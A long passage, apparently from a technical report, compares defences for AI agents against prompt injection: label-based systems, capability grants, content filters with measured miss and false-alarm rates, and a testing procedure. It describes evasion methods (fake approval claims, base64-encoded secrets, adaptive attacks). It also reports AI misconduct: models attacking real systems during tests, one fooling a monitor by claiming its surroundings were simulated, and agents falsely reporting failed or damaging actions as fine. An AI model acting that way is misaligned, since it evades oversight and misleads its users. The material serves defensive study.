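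A second leak came from outside the interpreter, where CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that has no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact, so enough attempts could reveal a whole secret. Garby and colleagues built Randori in a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such leaks. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot affect what an outsider can observe, except through whether a program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Endorsement can weaken the protection against untrusted data but not the protection of secrets.

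Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents their own copies of CaMeL and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent didn't follow the instruction, but it copied the summary, which included the planted text, into a written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a command to send the email.

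Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool's output, and data keeps its labels as it moves. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with the two channels. The change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

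### FIDES and labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets its planning model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of requiring a complete program at the start. It keeps a label on the model's context, meaning everything in its prompt. Under the combining rule, however, once an ordinary agent reads an untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision. If it also reads a secret file, a strict policy may stop it from acting or sending anything for the rest of the session.

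FIDES slows the spread by hiding untrusted results from the planning model. The model sees a name such as `#read_emails_0` instead of the emails, and can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also send a question about the contents to a second model that has no tools. The planning model can read the contents itself if it has to, but its context then becomes untrusted.

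Costa and colleagues tested these arrangements with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

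The middle column shows how much work can be blocked when labels spread. Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. In the travel tasks, there was little to recover because many tools could run even in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o also had trouble with the hidden values. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. None succeeded against either agent with the checks on. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data mainly keeps the agent useful. FIDES guarantees less secrecy than LLMbda. It blocks direct copies of secret data, but someone who can observe the order of an agent's tool calls may still infer something about that data.

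Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. By this measure, labels make an agent more independent, because it needs approval only when a call breaks the policy.

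Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The agent will then treat the whole email as trusted, so the user has to notice if an attacker has added an eleventh job. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop harmful requests, which is optimistic because the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved many unsafe ones.

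These labels have moved beyond research. In May 2026, Microsoft announced FIDES as part of Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). It has also described prototypes that use such labels with GitHub Copilot CLI, its command-line programming agent.

### LACUNA checks code before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES check each call when the agent reaches it, so an agent may already have changed one record when a check blocks the next step. LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues presented in May 2026, checks a whole piece of generated code before any of it runs. The model writes in Scala, a language whose compiler can track which resources the code uses. The surrounding program specifies the kind of result it needs, such as a whole number. If the code fails the check, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

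In one example, the agent must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. The model writes a line that subtracts the money and then one that returns a sentence instead of a number. Without an advance check, the program could change the balance and then fail. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100.

The compiler similarly lets generated code use a file or network connection only if the surrounding program supplies it, as with a capability token. When Scala's "safe mode" is on to block some ways around the compiler, a developer who supplies a file but no connection can be sure that the code will not send the file anywhere.

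LACUNA puts secrets in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code may process the contents only through functions that cannot write files, use the network or print to the screen, and the result stays wrapped. A company could let an outside model write the steps for analysing a confidential contract while a trusted model on its own computers reads the text.

Unlike CaMeL, LACUNA lets the model read untrusted text before it writes the next piece of code. Zhao and colleagues accept that an attacker may influence the model, so they limit what the resulting code can reach. In their AgentDojo tests, seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. An attacker can still succeed by misusing access that the task requires.

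Reading results along the way helped in some tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA completed 63.6% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. But with o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of the office tasks and LACUNA 55.5%. On 392 separate customer service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an ordinary agent solved 90.0%. That gap of 14 percentage points would matter to most companies, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". Weaker models also struggle to write Scala that the compiler accepts. It rejected 89% of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for one group of telecom tasks.

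### When the next step depends on what the text says

If a user asks an agent to do whatever today's to-do list requires, no program written before the agent reads the list can specify the right tools. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to look at the data before it can choose its next action. It had to in 5% of the office tasks, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks.

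FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the information the planning model receives. Suppose the user wants an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model gives the planning model only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into a hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could get a false meeting added to the calendar but could not turn the yes into an instruction to send a file. Costa and colleagues describe this method but left the restricted answers out of their main tests. The method works when someone can list the possible answers beforehand, which is impossible for an open-ended to-do list.

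A planning model can also write a program that makes its own safeguard ineffective. In Garby and colleagues' reruns of CaMeL without policy checks, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The program followed the rule that untrusted data may only select existing branches, but two attacks still succeeded.

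Fixed programs are even harder to write for an agent that operates a screen, because the planning model has to plan for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent took the branch for closing such notices and clicked the ad. A policy does little to prevent this because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

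Programs written in advance can also go wrong without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues found cases where one agent asked another for data from one period, received data from a nearby period, and carried on. An agent that read the reply might have noticed the mistake.

### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted, who may read each record and which tools need protection. A mistake in these decisions passes through every later check. For example, if a company labels its address book as trusted but lets strangers add entries through a web form, an attacker can add an address and it will be trusted.

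The published tests avoid much of this work. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clear test of the enforcement, but a company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. They also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because a planning model cannot write a program to process the output without one.

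Doshi and colleagues point out that labels take a lot of work to write by hand and are unreliable when a program guesses them. They propose that MCP should require every tool to tag its data. A calendar might tag an event as private, or as "unsure" if it may contain personal information, and the agent would then have to ask the user. A company can probably trust the tags on its own tools. In an open marketplace, someone would have to certify them, because a malicious supplier could label its output as trusted.

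### False content in an allowed field

Labels show where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. In the request about Project X, the user wants a summary of the emails, so the policy has to allow untrusted text in the body of the message. One email could make the reading model return an empty summary or report that a late project is on time, and the manager would receive that summary from the user's account. Requiring a trusted message body would prevent this, but it would also block every summary of the emails.

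The same problem is more expensive when the field contains payment details. Only two of 1,296 attempted attacks on Randori succeeded, and both were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Randori's planning model had endorsed the file because the task depended on it. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it also could not pay a genuine bill from a file. Garby and colleagues note that the 2025 tests of CaMeL included a successful attack of the same type, which CaMeL's developers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop. To catch a fake bill, a company still needs a separate check, such as a clerk's phone call to the supplier.

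## Comparing access limits with content filtering

A fake bill can pass every check on permissions and labels, because paying bills is the agent's job. A content filter might still stop it by examining the text. The filter can flag an email that demands urgent payment to a new bank account or contains instructions addressed to an AI. A rule that covers only accounts and amounts would miss both signs.

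A filter can also separate actions that look identical to a simple rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, but the user had asked for one, while the request for the other came from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs and a lower one in one pair. A model less than half that size gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs, so the result depends heavily on which model scores the calls.

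Filters suit agents whose work nobody can predict. A company can place one between the tools and the model without changing either or deciding in advance which recipients and amounts are legitimate. The agent keeps all its tools and loses only the content the filter blocks.

The argument for access limits is that an attacker can't get around a fixed limit by persuasion. Ray gives the example of an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies. It may not email personal information to an unapproved recipient, pay any recipient more than a set amount in a day, or send anything after the user withdraws its access. A program can check the last two exactly, but the first requires a judgement about what counts as personal information. If an attacker adds the word "preapproved" to a forbidden email, a model that judges the email may let it through. Adding the word doesn't change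 the payment cap, because the program that enforces the cap never reads the email.

Ray also measured how easily such claims mislead models. Adding a short claim of administrator approval to each of 35 attack instructions increased the share missed by eight of 11 models by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B missed 23% of the original instructions and 80% of the altered ones. The claim had no clear effect on the other three models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

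### How often filters are wrong

A filter misses some attacks and raises some false alarms, and its developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A filter's catch rate therefore means little unless its false-alarm rate is also reported.

Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta released in 2024, caught 54% of the attack instructions in AgentDojo and flagged 10% of the harmless ones, according to Ray. The test was hard for the classifier because Meta built it to detect harmful content, and some of AgentDojo's attack instructions look ordinary unless the filter also receives information about who gave them. On Ray's own set of examples, the classifier caught 85% with 9% false alarms.

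Newer models do much better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages for *BrowseSafe++*, most of them built around prompt injections found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning which kinds of page tend to contain attacks. The table gives results for the pages' HTML code. The catch rates follow from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures, since half the pages contain attacks.

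| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, counting refusals to answer as flags | 94% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Haiku's catch rate equals the best in the table, but it would block two thirds of harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose, has by far the best combination of catch rate and false alarms. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. However, its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, and a company's own data may look quite different. Its results also changed when it received the same pages as Markdown, a simpler text format. It then caught 94% of the harmful pages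 and flagged 7.4% of the clean ones.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows that a detector can score misleadingly well on data similar to its training data. Liu compared 15 detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82%, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69%. The Horizon-Labs detector also caught every attack in a set of simulated customer service records, but only 38% of those in BIPIA. Liu used fixed attacks, so these rates are upper limits on how well the detectors would do against an attacker trying to evade them.

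False alarms add up over a task because an agent may read several tool results before it finishes. At its usual threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, which interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged result was the message "Password updated." Horizon-Labs' detector interrupted none of these tasks, so a filter can avoid disrupting tasks if its developers train it on the kind of text the agent will read.

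A separate filter is worth having even when the agent runs on a strong model. Chen and colleagues asked models to look for attacks in a set of pages and, in a separate test, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 did both on about a fifth of the pages.

Chen and colleagues also had AI models rewrite failed attacks, using the target agent's responses as feedback, for up to 64 attempts. Success against Sonnet 5 rose from 2% of tasks to 31%, and against GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 65%. These attacks targeted agents rather than filters, but the increase suggests that testing any defence only against fixed attacks may overstate how well it works.

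### A filter and a cap on the invoice agent

An attacker can usually try more than once. If a filter misses a fraction *m* of attacks and the attempts are independent, then:

**Chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through = 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of AgentDojo's attack instructions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 95%. GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of the attacks on web pages, which makes the chance 16% for five attempts and 51% for 20. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which real attempts are not, and a fraudster who learns from each failure may succeed more often.

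With its daily cap and a clerk's checks, the hypothetical invoice agent can lose at most $30,000 in one episode, instead of the whole $400,000 balance. Suppose a fraudster sends five false invoices, the agent pays any that pass the filter, and a single success lets the fraudster take as much as the agent can pay. The table uses the two miss rates above only as an illustration, since neither comes from a test on invoices.

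| Barriers | Chance of a loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Filter with a 46% miss rate | 95% | $400,000 | About $382,000 |
| Filter with a 3.5% miss rate | 16% | $400,000 | About $65,000 |
| Cap and clerk | 100% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cap and clerk, plus the better filter | 16% | $30,000 | About $4,900 |

On these assumptions, the cap reduces the average loss more than the better filter does, even if the agent accepts every false invoice. To match the cap on average, a filter alone would have to miss fewer than about 1 false invoice in 65. The company would also have to trust that rate to hold against new fraudsters, whereas it can check the cap in the bank's settings. But the cap still allows a fraud of $30,000, and adding the filter cuts the average loss by more than four fifths.

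The filter also creates work for the clerk. If it flags 14.3% of genuine invoices and the company receives 1,000 genuine invoices for each false one, the clerk will review about 143 genuine invoices to find one fraud, which can lead to approval fatigue. A cap causes trouble only on days when the company owes more than $15,000.

The payment cap does not stop the agent from emailing one supplier's bank details to another, but a filter on outgoing messages might catch the leak.

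### How much useful work each method prevents

A filter can make an agent safer by blocking most of its tool calls, but the agent then completes fewer tasks. Ray used a small model to judge each of an agent's tool calls and ran 949 AgentDojo attacks. Successful attacks fell from 45 to four, but the filter blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack had worked there without the filter. A second filter blocked only 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, and the drop from 45 may be due to chance. Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. When Ray reran part of the test, five attacks succeeded only with the stricter filter. Ray used small models for both the agent and the filters, so frontier models would probably give better results.

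Fixed rules can have the opposite effect on usefulness. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 safety and security requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant, and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the requirements, 88 of them with only simple checks. For example, before an agent cancels a ticket, a program can check that the ticket belongs to the person asking and that the flight hasn't left.

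They then ran the agents twice, with the requirements only in the prompt and with code that enforced them as well.

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

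With enforcement, the agents never broke these rules, because the code rejected every call that would have broken one. The car and medical agents clearly completed more tasks, but the airline agent's gain could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because an agent that learned why a call had failed could correct it and continue instead of finishing with the wrong result.

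The comparison was between rules and instructions in a prompt, so it doesn't show that rules beat filters. It also covers agents whose jobs are narrow enough for someone to write the rules down. The remaining 33 requirements called for judgement, including staying neutral in tone, not inventing information, and not offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". A program could check for the word "compensation", but it would miss a customer who asked for "something for my trouble". Hong and colleagues recommend filters built on AI models for these requirements.

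Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found much greater drawbacks to access limits. Their programming agent worked on small tasks, some of which required it to upload a status report to an approved service. The attacks planted instructions to change protected files or send out a secret. One version of the agent had rules on the tools, files and destinations in each proposed call. Another ran in a strict sandbox with no network connection. A third combined the two and added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to approved destinations on the agent's behalf. The last version also searched each outgoing message for lines from files that held secrets.

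| Protection | Harmful attack runs, small set | Harmless runs completed, small set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on each call | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Rules, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
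| The same, with a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every harmful effect that Singh and Srinivasa measured, but it also stopped every upload. Uploads were the only harmless runs that failed, so the share of harmless runs lost, a quarter in one set and half in the other, depended on how many uploads each set contained. The mediator allowed uploads again, but it also let secrets through because it checked where a message was going and not what was in it.

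The two studies are consistent. Hong and colleagues' rules blocked actions that no proper task required, such as cancelling a flight that had already left. The sandbox blocked the network, which both the proper tasks and the attacks used.

Singh and Srinivasa also compared a commercial-style filter with a sandbox. The filter, SafeAgents, scans each proposed call and passes some doubtful cases to an AI judge. When it was used alone, four of eight valid attack runs did harm and all four harmless runs succeeded. The sandbox, OpenShell, allowed no harm in 12 attack runs, but both harmless uploads failed. With both defences in place and a mediator to send the uploads, all the harmless runs succeeded and two of seven valid attack runs did harm. In those two, the agent had encoded the secret file in base64, which turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols, and the calls never reached the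 judge. Singh and Srinivasa excluded 12 other runs because the judge failed to produce a readable verdict. They used one local model and wrote the tasks themselves, so the study is useful evidence of how these defences fail but weaker evidence of how often they do.

### DelegateGuard and what its permissions contain

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with unusually detailed permissions for agents that delegate work. Each capability token stands for a grant with seven parts. In the paper's example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent asks a second agent to format it.

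| Part of the grant | Main agent | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder: who may use it | The main agent | The formatting agent |
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Labels: which data it covers | Confidential contract clauses | Confidential contract clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Sinks: where the data may go | The user, internal systems | The user |
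| Depth: how many more handovers it allows | At least one | Fewer than the main agent's |
| Revocation: whether someone has cancelled it | Active | Active |

An agent can only pass on a weaker grant than its own. The new grant's purpose must be the same or narrower, and its labels, operations and sinks must all appear in the original. Its depth must be lower, so a chain of delegation always ends.

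When an agent proposes an action, the monitor tests six conditions:

1. The agent proposing the action holds the grant.
2. The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant covers every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the sink.
6. Nobody has cancelled this grant or any grant above it in the chain.

If any condition fails, the monitor blocks the action. Suppose the contract contains a planted instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address. The formatting agent may follow the instruction and propose the transfer, but the monitor blocks it because the address is not among the agent's sinks. The agent also can't create a helper with access to that address, because it can't pass on a sink it doesn't have.

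These extra parts stop attacks that a plain list of approved destinations would allow. In five tests, an agent tried to finish sending data after the user had cancelled the task. In another five, it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination. The list allowed all ten actions, and Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor refused them.

The protection depends on whoever writes the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues limited grants to what each task needed, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 succeeded. The monitor worked the same way in both tests, but in the second it was enforcing a grant that was too generous.

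### Why no permission check can close an allowed channel

Some attacks succeeded even with carefully granted permissions. In one workflow, an agent reviews code that has an unpublished security flaw and posts a comment for the programmers. The agent has permission to post on the comment page, but the page is public, so an attacker can read what it posts.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a whole class of monitors will fail here. These monitors may examine the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but they ignore what a message contains and how long it is. The proof works by comparing two messages:

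1. The agent proposes the comment "Please check the length of this input before copying it." This is its job, so the monitor allows it.
2. An attacker gets the agent to propose a different comment, which explains how to exploit the flaw.
3. The same agent proposes both comments, for the same purpose, with the same labels, through the same operation, to the same page, under the same active grant.
4. The monitor examines nothing else, so it has to give both comments the same answer. Since it allowed the helpful one, it allows the harmful one.
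5. Anyone can read the page, so the secret is out.

The argument applies to any secret and to any authorised sink that an outsider can observe. A more detailed grant would help only if it separated the helpful comment from the harmful one. Accurate labels cannot separate them here, because a reviewer has to know about the flaw to comment on it. Both comments therefore carry the secret label, and a rule that blocked one would block the other. Labels could separate them if the agent could write the helpful comment without reading about the flaw, because then only the harmful comment would carry the label.

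The proof doesn't apply if the company removes either condition. It could move the comments to a page outsiders can't read, or take away the agent's permission to post. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every approved sink as internal, the leaks through DelegateGuard disappeared.

They also tested complete workflows with scripted agents. Without protection, 73% of the attacked runs leaked data. DelegateGuard reduced this to 20%, with all the remaining leaks occurring through public comments, and every harmless task still succeeded. A content monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks but allowed only 20% of the harmless tasks to finish. This crude filter blocked confidential text even when it was going to the user who had asked for it. Using the filter only on the public comment page would have avoided most of those false alarms, and Tran-Truong and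 colleagues recommend combining access limits with this kind of targeted filtering.

### Fixed rules for the contents of a message

A fixed rule can check contents without an AI model. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, the search for secrets refused any upload containing a complete line from a file that held secrets. It stopped the leaks in the small set of tasks. In the larger set, one attack got past it twice by sending the secret value without the name that preceded it in the file, which left the line incomplete. Attacks that encoded the file in base64 also succeeded. A list of forbidden text always has this weakness, because an attacker can express the same secret in a form that isn't on the list.

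Singh and Srinivasa then tried a list of permitted text. The mediator would send only a fixed status message, either alone or with an encoded copy of a public template. This blocked both attacks. It also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule required a line break. After each refusal, the agent told its user that the upload had succeeded.

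A revised rule accepted several ways of writing a line break, decoded the attachment and compared the result with the public template. The mediator then allowed both harmless uploads and still refused both attacks. The test had only four runs, and Singh and Srinivasa wrote the revised rule after studying the earlier failures. But the test shows that a program can protect a public channel with certainty when someone knows in advance exactly what the agent should send. Nobody can write such a rule for a code review comment, because the company doesn't know what the comment should be, which is why it uses an agent. A filter or a human reader has to check the comment instead.

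### What Anthropic's filters would have stopped

Evidence from serious incidents favours filters more than the benchmark results do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which its models had attacked real systems during misconfigured security tests. It ran several of its filters on the records of three of these cases.

The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three sessions. They were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, so Anthropic also tested them on the models' actions alone. In that test, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every session, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

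Claude Code's auto mode and Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards, gave mixed results.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
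| An internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident after the model described the harm |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, and auto mode blocked that too. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. The internal model's actions looked like a normal security exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit.

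The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But if the reasoning were always removed, the monitor could miss other incidents. It caught the internal model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done, and flagged nothing in that model's tool calls and results.

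These tests used only records of attacks, so they do not show how often the same filters would interrupt ordinary work. Anthropic does not run its cyber classifiers or auto mode during security tests because they flag too much, so the filters that would have stopped the attacks were off when the attacks happened.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, that one access limit would have done more than any of the filters. But a configuration mistake left the tests connected, and no other safeguard backed up the missing limit. A filter helps with this kind of failure because a mistake that opens a network connection does not normally turn off a classifier too.

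### Matching the method to the harm

Access limits suit harms that a company can describe in terms of amounts, accounts, files or destinations. Filters suit harms that depend on meaning.

| Possible harm | Main control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends too much | A cap that the agent can't change | Wrong payments below the cap |
| It deletes data that its task doesn't involve | No permission to delete | A forgotten credential or a mistake in the settings |
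| It refunds a ticket for a flight that has left | A fixed check on the ticket | Rules that are too vague to program |
| It gives dangerous advice or invents a policy | A content filter | Errors that the filter misses |
| It puts a secret in a message that it has permission to send | Limits on what it can read and whom it can write to, plus a check on the contents | Secrets in a form that the check misses |
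| It pays a believable fake bill | A cap, plus a filter or a phone call to the supplier | One or more losses up to the cap |

A company needs both access limits and content filtering when the agent must keep a permission that an attacker could misuse even within those limits, and the resulting loss would be more than the company can accept. The last two rows are examples. If the loss would be irreversible and very large, even a good filter may not be enough, so a person should approve each action or the agent should not have the permission.

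Access limits should come first, because they reduce the number of places where a filter has to work. A filter that flags 14% of harmless text would be intolerable on every page and email an agent reads, but on ten outgoing emails a day it would give a clerk only one or two to check. The filter should also only be able to block actions, not override a fixed access limit. Otherwise, an attacker who fooled the filter would get past both.

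The invoice agent's email tool could use this arrangement. The company can first restrict the agent to the addresses in the supplier files and let it open only the file of the supplier it is writing to. An email could still reveal something from another supplier's message in the shared mailbox, so a filter would check the text. If the emails are simple enough, the company could instead replace free text with a form that contains only the supplier's own invoice number and one of six standard reasons for the delay. It may not need the filter then, because the form has no room for anyone's bank details.

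## Checking whether the barriers hold in practice

An email form that limits the agent to six standard answers protects suppliers' bank details only if the agent has no other way to send a message. A password someone forgot to remove or a mistake in the network settings could give it one without anybody noticing. Someone therefore has to test the barriers on the agent as it will actually run, before an attacker or an accident exposes a gap.

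### What failed in 290 reported cases

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents damaging or exposing files, or having flaws that could let them do so. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

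The software around the model (the harness and its safeguards) contributed to 218 of the reports, or three quarters. The model contributed to 168, and the user's review of requests contributed to 105. These figures overlap because a report could have several causes, and the figures in the table also overlap.

| Failure in the surrounding software | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 | A user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
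| Rules on the built-in tools that did not cover the shell | 77 | An agent could not open a file with its reading tool but could open it with a shell command |
| Filters that judged a command by its wording instead of its effect | 52 | A filter blocked one way of deleting files but not others |
| Sandboxes that blocked proper work or protected too little | 41 | An agent deleted project files that were inside its sandbox |

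Only 21 of the reports involved prompt injection. In 130, the model simply did the wrong thing, such as deleting files the user had asked it to archive. A company that tests its barriers only against attackers would miss these more common errors.

The agents' own accounts of the damage were unreliable. In cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account another 11% of the time. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the reports recorded whether the user could recover it.

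These percentages describe the reports, not agents in general, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. A popular product will also attract more complaints than an obscure one. Secret leaks are probably underrepresented, because users can't report leaks they never discover.

### A test in five steps

A company can look for these failures before it deploys an agent. The tester should use a copy of the system with invented records, because a harmful action that gets past the barriers on the live system would cause a real accident.

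| Step | What the tester does | Result that should stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the inventory with reality | Uses the agent's own account to try everything on the list, and many things that are not on it | The agent can reach something dangerous that nobody listed |
| 2. Try each barrier alone | Attempts a harmful action with the other barriers off | A fixed limit fails even once, or a filter misses more than the company's loss estimate allows |
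| 3. Remove one barrier | Turns off each barrier in turn and leaves the rest on | The failure of a single barrier would allow a loss that the company can't accept |
| 4. Time the detection | Has the agent do something harmless that should raise an alarm | Nobody notices within the time that the loss estimate assumes |
| 5. Rehearse revocation and recovery | Cancels the agent's access during a task, then restores the data | Some of the access still works, or the restored data is incomplete or too old |

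The analyst who wrote the inventory tried some forbidden actions before the barriers were in place. The tester now repeats those trials on the machine where the agent will run, with the final settings. Writing down the expected result before each trial helps, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. The tester should also try every route to each resource.

The tester should try each barrier alone, because when several are on, one that works can hide another that fails. Before that, the tester should attempt the harmful action with no barriers on. If the action fails even then, its failure with a barrier on doesn't show that the barrier works. The tester should also check for the damage itself, such as a missing record, instead of relying on the agent's report. To test for leaks, the tester can replace each secret with a unique, meaningless string and search for that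 string wherever data could arrive.

Testing a fixed limit takes only a few trials of each kind of request: just below the limit, just above it, and with odd inputs such as the "not a number" value that defeated an early version of ScopeGate. Testing a filter takes many more. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, the chance that it catches 60 in a row is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. A tester who sees 60 catches and no misses can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 catches in a row. Either result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

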